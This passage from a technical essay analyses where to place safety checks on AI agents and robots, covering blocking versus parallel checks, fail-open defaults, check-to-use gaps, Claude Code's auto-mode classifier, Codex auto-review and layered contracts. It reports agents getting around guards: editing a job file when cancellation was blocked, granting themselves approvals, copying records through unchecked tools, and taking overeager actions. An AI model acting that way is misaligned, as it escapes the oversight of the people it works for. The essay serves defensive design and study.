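With invented times, suppose the check takes 2 seconds, the model takes 1.2 seconds to propose the refund, and the refund takes 0.3 seconds.

| Arrangement | Harmless refund finishes | Forbidden refund |
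|---|---|---|
| Parallel check | after 1.5 s | Goes through at 1.5 s; the check objects at 2 s |
| Blocking check | after 3.5 s | Never starts |
| Model starts at once, but its calls wait for the check | after 2.3 s | Never starts |

The third arrangement adds only 0.8 seconds, the difference between the check's running time and the model's own delay, and wastes some computing when the check finds a problem. It suits agents whose model only writes text before its first tool call.

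A parallel check is enough on its own only if its slowest result arrives before the earliest irreversible effect, or if the agent has no irreversible tools. An agent that only looks things up can safely use one. OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would cost or risk too much, and parallel checks when speed matters more.

Human approval is a blocking check with no time limit. When a call needs approval, the SDK records the request, pauses the run and returns its state, which the developer's program can store and use to resume the run later. A software agent can therefore wait overnight, which a robot in an aisle could not do, but the facts behind the call may change during the wait.

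### When the guard itself fails

A check can also crash, time out or fail to start. When this happens, OpenAI's Guardrails library, a separate package that adds ready-made checks to a model, lets the run continue by default. In an example from OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a check's settings contain an invalid model name, and the library reports that the check found nothing wrong. A spelling mistake can therefore disable a guard, and tests with harmless requests won't reveal it. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although in machine safety the term usually means that a fault leads to a safe state. A stricter setting, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error instead.

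If a check fails to run on a share *f* of calls and misses a share β of dangerous calls otherwise, letting unchecked calls through gives a miss rate of

*f* + (1 − *f*)β.

With β = 5% and *f* = 2%, allowing unchecked calls raises the miss rate to 6.9%. Blocking them lowers it to 4.9% but adds about 2 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. These figures assume that the check fails at random. An attacker who can crash it, perhaps with a very long input, raises *f* to 100% for the harmful calls.

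A guard should block an irreversible call when it has no verdict. OpenAI recommends this for sensitive cybersecurity work, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the same behaviour in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's coding agent, Codex, receives a timeout message that is separate from a refusal and notes that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

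### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose an agent confirms that the account number on an invoice matches the supplier's record. Someone then edits the record before the agent pays, and the money goes to the new account. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and found that 56 could go wrong in this way. They tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of calls detected at most 25% of the problems because it used only the tools' descriptions. Merging the two calls into one tool worked better and cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. Together,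 the three remedies reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

Merging shortens the gap by a factor of about 24, which helps against accidental changes, but an attacker who can time the edit may still succeed. A conditional action closes the gap. The agent asks the database to pay only if the supplier's record is still version 7, and the database makes the comparison and the payment in one indivisible step. Few websites offer anything like this to an agent that clicks through their pages. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes follow-on work that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change between the agent's decision and its click.

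A tool call can also change after review. Claude Code lets users install hooks, small programs that can edit a call before it runs. If a hook edits a call after the review, Claude Code can deny the call. If the user changes the permission mode during a review, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required one.

Even an unchanged call can do more than its text suggests. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one exact command, which saves selected changes to a project's history. The project contained a hook that first selected every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the saved version included an edit that the user had not selected. Wang planted the hook, so the rate doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary projects. The proposed remedy binds each approval to a person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry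 time. It prevented one agent or session from using another's approval, but it made no significant difference to the hook's effect, because the command matched its approval in every field.

A guard can run a command first and then judge its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that does this for shell commands. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a language model a short report of the changes. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. Because Caper keeps the same state that the model approved, nothing can change between the check and the action.

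They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a matching task in which the same command was harmless.

| Judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Language model with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

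The conversation doesn't help distinguish a dangerous command from its harmless twin, so a judge that relies on it can prevent harm only by blocking both. This is an example of Ray's information limit. Predicting a command's effects reduced harm slightly more than observing those effects, but left the judge so uncertain that it still blocked most of the harmless twins.

A trial run can include only actions whose effects a snapshot can reverse, so it can't include sending a payment. A malicious program might also detect the trial and behave well until it ends. Wu and colleagues also tested a design in which the agent reviews and undoes its own changes afterwards. On a second set of 682 tasks, this design left harm in 21.2% of them, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval, partly because the agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

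### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user before most of these actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, in which a second model makes most of the approval decisions (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

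The March design first sorts out the calls that need no review:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run the code formatter.
- Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of other agents.

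Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission for any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous calls skip the review. A narrow rule can still let an unexpected argument through. Users who worry about this can send every shell command to the classifier, except deletions of critical folders, which have their own safeguard. Anthropic says this setting trades speed for coverage.

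The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs a single token, block or allow, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. If it blocks the call, the same model receives the same text with a different final instruction, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict. The second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation on that text. The arrangement resembles AESOP, in which a fast detector calls a slow reasoner, except that here the agent waits for the verdict.

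Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and its tool results from the classifier's input. The agent's messages might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by stating that the user had already approved the action, and tool results are where an attacker's instructions usually enter. The classifier still receives the user's messages and the tool calls, which are often enough to judge an action. For example, a call that posts the contents of a password file to an unknown website is suspicious whatever prompted it.

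The classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list or made it up. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at detecting overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised in an attempt to help. When Anthropic gave it only the calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. By Ray's theorem, extra information can't make the best possible judge worse, so the decline in detection must come from how this particular model used the information. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex does receive tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning.

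Two other parts of auto mode cover the remaining interception points. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier reviews the task before the second agent starts, then any of its actions that need review, and finally its whole history. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the second agent's report, with a warning at the top.

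When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, a run with no user present ended at this point, but according to Anthropic, such a run now continues with the action blocked.

### Error rates and average delay

Anthropic published these figures for the March version.

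| Stage | False alarms (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The two stages work in series, so the second can only clear calls that the first has flagged. Of 1,000 harmless calls, the filter flags 85. The reasoning stage clears 81 of these and blocks the other four. Of 1,000 overeager actions, the filter would flag 934, and the reasoning stage would wrongly clear 104 of those.

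Using both stages makes long sessions possible. A session of harmless calls would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 calls on average with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

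Let *t*<sub>1</sub> be the time for the filter and *t*<sub>2</sub> the time for the reasoning stage. Every harmless call that reaches the classifier waits for the filter, and 8.5% also wait for the reasoning, so the average delay is

*t*<sub>1</sub> + 0.085*t*<sub>2</sub>.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the filter or the reasoning takes. If the filter took 0.4 seconds and the reasoning 4 seconds, the average checked call would take 0.74 seconds, compared with 4 seconds if the model reasoned about every call. If half of all calls were exempt from checking, the average over all calls would be 0.37 seconds. The slowest calls would still take 4.4 seconds or more, which a coding agent can tolerate.

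### Tests on harder cases

Ordinary work contains few borderline cases, so for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. In one, a user wanted some old jobs cancelled on a shared computer where coworkers had jobs with similar names. In April 2026, auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions in these tests. Ji and colleagues note that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

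Part of the failure came from the exemptions. The classifier never received edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed anything. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. The classifier might have blocked the command, but it never checked the edit. The test environments made this workaround easy by keeping the job lists inside the project folder. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did receive and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

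Wu and colleagues found that auto mode had a modest benefit. On their 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, although the two ran in different agent programs. Replacing the classifier with Caper inside Claude Code reduced harm from 14.8% to 10%. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier in both cases, so this comparison concerns auto mode's design, not the model Anthropic normally uses.

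Anthropic has since improved the classifier, which now receives the user's standing project instructions. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings.

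The same August article reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on. This is weak evidence that the guard works, because even without it the attacks succeeded against the newest models only 0.09% of the time on average. Willison (2026), an independent developer, has asked for more independent confirmation.

### People compared with the classifier

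The August article also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also counted the disagreements, and the rest of the table is calculated from those counts.

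| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If each tester had reviewed every command after the classifier, the share caught would have risen from 89% to 89.6%. The refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

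The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the borderline requests that Ji and colleagues used. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a guard that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that people who approve dozens of commands a day are probably worse than the classifier at catching dangerous ones, but someone protecting their own database may catch more than 13.6%.

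Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was graded by a model, and all of these results are Anthropic's own reports about its product.

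### Reviewing plans or single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If so, a designer should ask people to review the plan and have software check the individual tool calls.

This doesn't follow from the two rates, because users reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. A plan may solve the wrong problem or touch more files than the user wants. Claude Code users ask for a change by choosing "No, keep planning", which presumably counts as a rejection. If 1% of plans were dangerous and users caught every one, only one of the 39 percentage points would concern safety. Most single requests are harmless, so even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Planting a dangerous step in some plans, as the August experiment did with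 commands, would show how many people notice it.

The better reasons to review a plan are that it arrives once per task, before the reviewer has grown tired of approving things, and that it can reveal harmful combinations such as the solvent and the welding station. The calls still need their own checks, because a step such as "remove the build files" reads the same whether the command deletes only those files or the source code too. Claude Code combines plan review with checks on calls by letting a user approve a plan and then have the agent carry it out in auto mode.

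People can also review a few selected actions if software decides most cases first. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach, and a reviewing model checks only the requests to exceed those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI.

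| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing model | 720 |
| Refused by the reviewing model | 7 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With the reviewing model, users faced three requests instead of 720, few enough that a person may well read each one carefully. But the reviewer denied only 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in OpenAI's own tests, so some dangerous requests would go through without a person seeing them. A person also wouldn't see anything harmful that the agent does inside the sandbox.

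### The cart's door request

The guard for the cart's door request should be a blocking action-level check inside the function that sends the request. Only this function should hold the password for the building's software. Otherwise the planner might reach the lock through another tool, much as Ji and colleagues' agent cancelled jobs by editing a file.

The function looks for an unexpired approval for the same door, cart and trip in the record that the planner can't write to. It then marks the approval as used and sends the request in one indivisible step, so two requests can't use the same approval. If the building's software can make the comparison, the check belongs there, because that leaves no gap between the check and the unlocking.

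| Question | Choice for the door |
|---|---|
| Blocking or parallel? | Blocking |
| What does the guard receive? | The exact request and the approval record, but none of the planner's explanations |
| What if the record can't be reached? | Send nothing, wait clear of the doorway and call a worker |
| How long is an approval valid? | For one request, within a few minutes |
| What if the planner hands the request to another agent? | The same function checks it, so the other agent's instructions don't matter |

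A record lookup takes a fraction of a second. The designer could also add a language model that checks a camera image for strangers outside. Wu and colleagues' approvals took 3.2 seconds at the median and 6.4 seconds at the 95th percentile, and the cart could wait at the door that long. This model should only be able to refuse, so that a misleading sign in the picture can't cause the door to open. The image also goes out of date while the model examines it, so the door should open just before the cart passes through and lock again behind it.

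Someone still has to approve the requests, and a worker who gets 50 a day from the cart may start approving them without looking, as the testers did. Staff can instead approve regular trips in advance, for example by allowing the east door to open once for this cart between 14:00 and 14:10. The worker then receives a request only when the cart needs a door outside its schedule.

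## Verifying the guards together with their timing

The door check completes the cart's set of guards. The designer now has to show five things about the set as a whole:

1. Every action that could do harm passes through a guard.
2. Each guard implements its rule.
3. Each guard's answer takes effect in time.
4. The fallback works from every state in which a guard may call it.
5. Whatever one layer assumes, another layer or a measurement guarantees.

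One gap can undo the rest. A correct and fast door check achieves nothing if a second program can also unlock the door.

### The aircraft standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, deals with most of these points for aircraft, mainly drones. It covers functions that were not developed to aviation's normal standards, such as a neural network that steers. The designer surrounds such a function with trusted components in a Simplex arrangement and adds a trusted check on incoming data. In one example, the untrusted function is a human pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over and climbs away. The US Air Force has fitted such a system to its F-16s.

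The standard defines where such an arrangement can be relied on. For each fallback *i*, let *F*<sub>*i*</sub> be the set of states from which it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor *j*, let *M*<sub>*j*</sub> be the set of states in which it can detect misbehaviour. The covered states are

*D* = (*F*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *F*<sub>2</sub> ∪ …) ∩ (*M*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *M*<sub>2</sub> ∪ …),

and the designer must ensure that the arrangement operates only within *D*. If the cart's scanner faces forwards and the team has tested the brakes only on dry floors, *D* contains forward travel on dry floors and nothing else. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, an account of how the standard was revised, give two ways to deal with a gap: add a monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there. Forbidding the cart to reverse would have a side effect, because backing out is how it leaves a closed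 zone. A rear scanner is the better choice.

The formula can overstate coverage. A state belongs to *D* if some monitor and some fallback both work there, even if the fallback doesn't protect against the hazard that the monitor detects. In an aisle, for example, the collision monitor and the "drive to the charger" fallback both work, but driving to the charger doesn't protect a person standing in the way. The designer should therefore work out *D* separately for each hazard.

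Nagarajan and colleagues also explain that the guard's components need the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed without the guard. If a planner's mistake could kill someone, the whole guard has to meet the strictest level, including the code that checks its inputs. The fallback may perform worse than the planner, but it must be safe wherever the planner is allowed to operate.

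### Finding the ways around a guard

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, October 2026) describes guards for a simulated agent that organises medical evacuation flights. The agent acts through tool calls, and its rules cover where patient records may go, which approvals a flight needs and what a medical aircraft may carry. The guard tries each call on a copy of its model of the world and lets the call through only if the result breaks no rule.

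The guard blocked an attack that would have leaked a patient's record through a data feed. The team later found that the agent could get the same result by copying the record directly to the forbidden place. Of the five tools that could place a record, calls to three never reached the location check. The team found these three through separate accidents, one of them when a live agent did things in an unusual order. They then wrote a test that tries to place a record somewhere forbidden with each of the five tools and requires a refusal every time.

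The agent could also grant itself the approval it needed. The event log had a field for who performed each action, but the guard did not check it. The guard now accepts an approval only from someone other than the agent.

For the cart, the designer would list everything that can turn the wheels: the planner's commands, the joystick that staff use, the maintenance software, and a ramp if the brakes are off. A guard inside the motor controller covers the first three. To keep the cart from rolling down a ramp, it needs brakes that grip when the power fails. For the door, the designer would try to unlock it from every other account and program on the network and check that each attempt fails. Such a list can still omit a path nobody knows about, which is another reason to give only one function the password.

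### Comparing a guard with an independent engine

A designer can check whether a guard implements its rule by running a second program on the same events and comparing the verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues did this for their rules about order and deadlines, using MonPoly, an existing engine that checks event logs against rules in temporal logic. They gave it the logs of 18 evacuation scenarios, with 32 points in time. Their own monitor and MonPoly reported violations at the same six points.

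They also tried another engine, DejaVu, whose basic form can't express time limits. It found five of the six, missing a flight that had every approval but left too late for an urgent patient. This disagreement was expected, but the comparison also exposed a mistake in how the team's software had placed events in the exported log.

The agreement with MonPoly is good evidence for a small part of the system. Two of the six formulas never fired because no scenario lacked a flight clearance or a launch approval. For those two, the test shows only that neither program raises false alarms. Deleting a clearance from one of the logs would have tested them. MonPoly did not check the rules about location or the meaning of text. Both programs also read the same log and used the same team's interpretation of the rules, so a missing event or a misunderstood rule would cause errors in both. The programs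 also agreed on a second set of scenarios, about military supplies, but the team had built it as a copy of the first.

Random variation revealed a fault that the hand-written scenarios had missed. The guard stored an approval under the partner's name but sometimes looked it up under the partner's network. As a result, it refused all 33 harmless requests of one kind. The hand-written attack contained no approval, so it could not expose the mismatch.

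### Proving that an answer comes in time

ASTM requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to choose, start and carry out the fallback. This period is longer than the cart's reaction time, which ends when the brakes grip. An emergency stop takes 0.05 seconds to begin and 1.05 seconds in all.

For a small fixed program, an engineer can prove a worst-case execution time. They limit how often each loop can repeat, find the slowest path through the program, and add up the longest time the processor can need for each step on that path. If the cart's guard needs at most 2 microseconds to check one scanner distance, it needs at most 2 milliseconds to check all 1,000. If a more urgent task can interrupt it once, for up to 1 millisecond, the total is at most 3 milliseconds, within the 5 milliseconds allowed for computation. The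 proof requires a limit on every loop and every interruption. It is easier for simple processors, because on a fast modern chip the time for one step can depend on what the chip did before.

Measurements alone don't give such a limit. Kekatos and colleagues ran every evacuation scenario 1,000 times, which gave 65,000 timings. Their monitors took 5.2 microseconds per event on average, but 1% of events took longer than 13.3 microseconds. These times were measured on a fast laptop chip and exclude the language model and the network. The part that judges text was only a list of suspicious words, so a real classifier would take longer. The slowest events could also take far longer than the average. In the delivery robot's guard that Jäger and colleagues tested, the slowest check took almost 150 times as long as the average one.

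Nobody can prove a worst-case response time for a language model on a remote server, so the designer proves two simpler things: that the cart's 10-second timeout always takes effect, and that the cart stays safe while it waits. The first is easy to prove because the timer is a small fixed program. For the second, AESOP has a similar theorem for a drone, and the argument is easier for a cart because it can stand still.

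The timer must not depend on the program that calls the model, since a crash in that program could stop the timer too. A safer design has the fast guard keep the cart out of the unfamiliar zone by default, until the guard receives a fresh permission. The cart then stays out if the program crashes, the network stalls or the answer is slow.

### Contracts between layers

Guards that are each correct can still fail together if one relies on something that no other part provides. A contract states what a layer assumes about the other layers and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends including time limits among these assumptions and having a component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail.

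| Part of the cart | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Route planning | The cart stays within 0.1 m of its route | The route stays at least 0.1 m outside every closed zone, with no turn too sharp for the controller |
| Path controller | The turns are gentle enough and the tyres grip | The cart stays within 0.1 m of its route |
| Fast guard | The brakes slow the cart by 1.5 m/s every second, and new boundaries arrive while it can still stop | The cart stops before any obstacle or boundary |

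The designer then identifies what guarantees each assumption. Route planning and the path controller guarantee each other's assumptions, except for tyre grip. No layer can guarantee grip or braking, so the designer needs to measure them. The planner also cannot guarantee that every new boundary will arrive in time, because someone may hang up a notice just ahead of the cart. The safe waiting state has to cover this case.

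The 0.1 m itself can come from a proof. Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, derive such a margin for a slow planner with a faster controller. Let *V* be a quantity that is never less than the square of the distance between the planned and actual positions, and let *u* be the size of the planner's command. With their controller, one step changes *V* to at most

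(1 − λ)*V* + λγ²*u*²,

where λ (between 0 and ½) and γ are constants of the robot and its controller. If *V* is no more than γ²*u*<sub>max</sub>² at the start, it can never rise above that value, so the robot always stays within

ε = γ*u*<sub>max</sub>

of the planned position. The margin is proportional to the planner's largest command. If the cart's 0.1 m holds for commands of up to 1 m/s², limiting the planner to 0.5 m/s² would halve it.

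In their example, a simulated robot drives through a maze with corridors as narrow as 0.75 units, and its planner runs once per second. If the controller runs twice per second, the margin is at most 0.23 on each side, which leaves the planner a strip at least 0.29 wide. If the controller runs only once per second, the margin is 0.83 and no safe plan exists. However, in this design, the faster controller also reduced the largest command that the planner could give.

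The guarantee has a gap between planning steps. The controller keeps the robot near the planned path at every control step, but the planner checks that path against the walls only once per second, so the path may cut a corner between checks. The robot never left the safe area in the simulation, but a cart at full speed would travel 1.5 m between checks. The proof also assumes that the robot's motion is linear and that nothing pushes it off course.

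*Unified Multi-Rate Control* (Rosolia, Singletary and Ames, 2020) extends the idea to three layers and to robots with more complicated motion. A top layer picks the next area to enter, a middle layer plans a path, and a fast layer keeps the error within a fixed set. The method also divides the motors' strength between the planned path and corrections. For example, the planned path might use at most 1.2 of the cart's 1.5 m/s² of braking, so that 0.3 is always left for corrections. If the top layer chooses a new area that the middle layer can't reach safely, the middle layer continues towards the old one, and the paper proves that a safe path to it still exists. All of this assumes that the fast layer can find a suitable command for every permitted error and every permitted plan, which the designer has to show separately.

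### Multiplying the probabilities

These contracts either hold or fail, but a language model reads a notice correctly only some of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. Its example is a care-home robot that visits three rooms to check on the residents.

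- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the house rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether the current situation is one for which the robot is approved. It blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer runs in the control loop. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

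Let *U*, *O* and *F* be the events that these three contracts hold. The probability that all of them hold is

P(*U*) × P(*O* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U* and *O*).

With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.999, the product is 0.93. Each later value is conditional on the earlier contracts holding. Out of 10,000 tasks, the user layer's contract holds in 9,500, the operational layer's in 98% of those, or 9,310, and the functional layer's in 99.9% of those, or about 9,301. A success rate measured over all 10,000 tasks would therefore be wrong for the later layers. In the paper's own illustration, the product is 0.857 with conditional rates and 0.787 with rates measured over all tasks.

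The weakest layer limits the result. Making the functional layer perfect would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the 93%, while raising the user layer from 95% to 97% would add about 2 points.

If the designer knows only each layer's overall failure rate, the worst case is that no two layers fail on the same task. With the paper's rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, all three contracts therefore hold in at least 77% of tasks. Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds back the rates at which pairs of layers fail together. They call the result a tighter lower bound, but it is an upper bound, because the formula counts a task in which all three layers fail as no failure. In their example it gives 0.830, above the exact value of 0.826. That exact value should equal the 0.857 from the product, since both formulas describe the same probability. They differ because the illustrative inputs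 contradict each other.

### Two guards for the same hazard

The product treats any broken contract as unsafe, even when another layer prevents the harm. If the planner misses a closed zone that is already on the map, the fast guard still stops the cart. For two guards against the same hazard, the designer needs the probability that both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

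If two parallel guards each miss 10% of dangerous cases, the earlier figure of 1% missed by both applies only when their errors are independent. If the second guard misses half of what the first missed, 5% of dangerous cases get past both. If the guards are copies of one model with the same information, 10% get past both, the same as with one guard.

Shared errors therefore have opposite effects on the two calculations. If two layers with different duties each fail 10% of the time, both do their duty in 81% of cases when their failures are independent, and in 85% when they fail together 5% of the time. But if two guards with the same failure rates back each other up, that overlap raises the chance that both miss a hazard from 1% to 5%. Bensalem and colleagues note that different language models also tend to share errors, because they learn from much of the same text. They recommend deriving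 the functional layer's checks from a model of the robot's motion that is independent of the language model.

The overlap between two guards' misses is hard to measure. In a test with 100 dangerous cases, a guard with a 10% miss rate misses only about ten, and only those ten show how often the second guard fails when the first does. If the second guard misses five of them, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 24% to 76%.

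### Open problems, and whether three layers are required

Bensalem and colleagues describe their probabilities as targets, not certificates that a designer could use today, and list three open problems. The first is estimating the probabilities. Each step of an agent depends on the previous ones, which breaks the assumptions of standard statistics, and changing the language model makes the old estimates useless. The second is handling assumptions that fail slightly. If the cart strays 0.12 m instead of 0.1 m, an ordinary contract no longer guarantees anything, even though the cart would enter a closed zone by at most 0.02 m. They want guarantees that weaken in proportion to the error, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much two readings of a notice differ. The third is agents that give each other instructions, because a message may carry a false belief without containing a forbidden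 request.

They also claim that an agent needs at least three separately certified layers. They argue that the three kinds of safety become checkable at different times, because a plan exists before the robot observes the world and the state of the world is known before the robot moves. By this argument, any design with fewer layers must either leave something unchecked or contain the same three stages implicitly.

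The second half of that claim makes it hard to refute, because it counts one program that performs three checks at three times as three layers. The argument therefore shows that checks are needed at several times, but not that they need separate components. Separate components do have the practical advantage of being easier to inspect.

The argument also depends on requiring the first check to finish before the agent observes anything. Under the paper's definitions, the information available later includes everything available earlier, so a guard that examines each action just before it takes effect has the request, the rules and the state of the world. It could enforce all three kinds of rule before any unauthorised action begins. But it would not give early warning, so it may stop the cart halfway through a job that should never have started. An agent that only sends messages has no motion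 to control, so it may not need a functional layer. Kekatos and colleagues also divide their rules into three kinds, but state that they do not claim that exactly three are necessary.

The paper reports no experiments. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control loops, and that a layer could satisfy its contract by blocking everything.

### What clean test runs can support

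A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but checking those assumptions takes tests under real conditions, which cover only the cases someone tried. The braking formula is certain to hold for a cart that slows by 1.5 m/s every second, but only tests can show that this cart does so. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that testing can show where to set an alarm threshold, but that it provides evidence rather than a guarantee.

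If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives, for small *p*,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 runs finish without a failure, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If one run fails, the same claim needs about 4,700 runs in total. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure, which is one reason to use proofs instead of tests where possible.

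Small test sets leave a guard's miss rate uncertain. None of nine hand-written attacks got past the strictest setting of Kekatos and colleagues' evacuation guard, but the 95% interval for its miss rate reaches 29.9%. In 400 random scenarios, some of them harmless, the guard again missed no attack, and the interval shrank to 0–1.8%. Those scenarios were variations on seven kinds of situation, so they don't show how the guard would handle other kinds.

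A high safety rate per step can also be misleading. An agent that is safe in 99.9% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent steps without a failure, and the cart's control loop completes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. To be 99% safe over 1,000 steps, the agent can fail in only about one step in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 independent steps without a failure. But successive steps in the control loop are nearly identical, so they are not independent, and a million cycles without a failure during one quiet afternoon are weak evidence of safety.

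The runs should also contain the hazard. If a person steps out on one trip in 100, 3,000 trips without a miss test the collision guard only 30 times. That supports a miss rate below about 10%, but not below 0.1%. The designer should stage encounters with a dummy and count those instead of trips.

### The evidence for the cart

| Claim | Evidence | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|
| Every movement and door request passes a guard | Forbidden requests from every account, joystick and maintenance tool, each refused | Someone adds a tool or an account |
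| The fast guard implements its rule | Proof of the braking formula, and a second program that gives the same verdicts on recorded drives | The rule or the code changes |
| The brakes grip within 50 ms | Worst-case execution time for the code, and measured delays for the scanner and brakes | The processor, its other tasks or the brakes change |
| Braking works wherever the cart may drive | Brake tests with the heaviest load, on a wet floor and on the steepest ramp | The load limit, tyres or floor change |
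| The cart stays within 0.1 m of its route | Proof for the controller, and the largest deviation on recorded drives | The controller, speed limit or load limit changes |
| The planner recognises closure notices | Miss rate on a large set of real and staged notices | The model, its instructions or the style of the notices changes |

Only the last claim depends on how well the language model performs. When the model's provider releases a new version, the designer has to repeat the test on notices but can keep the other five results. ASTM gives the same reason for using trusted guards in aircraft: the manufacturer can upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval.

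## Testing one placement against another

The evidence for the cart shows that each guard works where the designer put it, but not that it would do worse in another layer. To find out, the designer has to run the same agent with the same guard on the same tasks and change only the layer the guard is in.

### A fair comparison

Moving a guard changes both what information it receives and when it runs. A guard on the plan can use the planned steps as well as the request, but it runs later than a guard on the request. After testing each placement, the designer can separate these effects with a third test, in which the guard runs at the later point but receives only the request. Any difference between this test and the one with the guard on the request is then due to timing.

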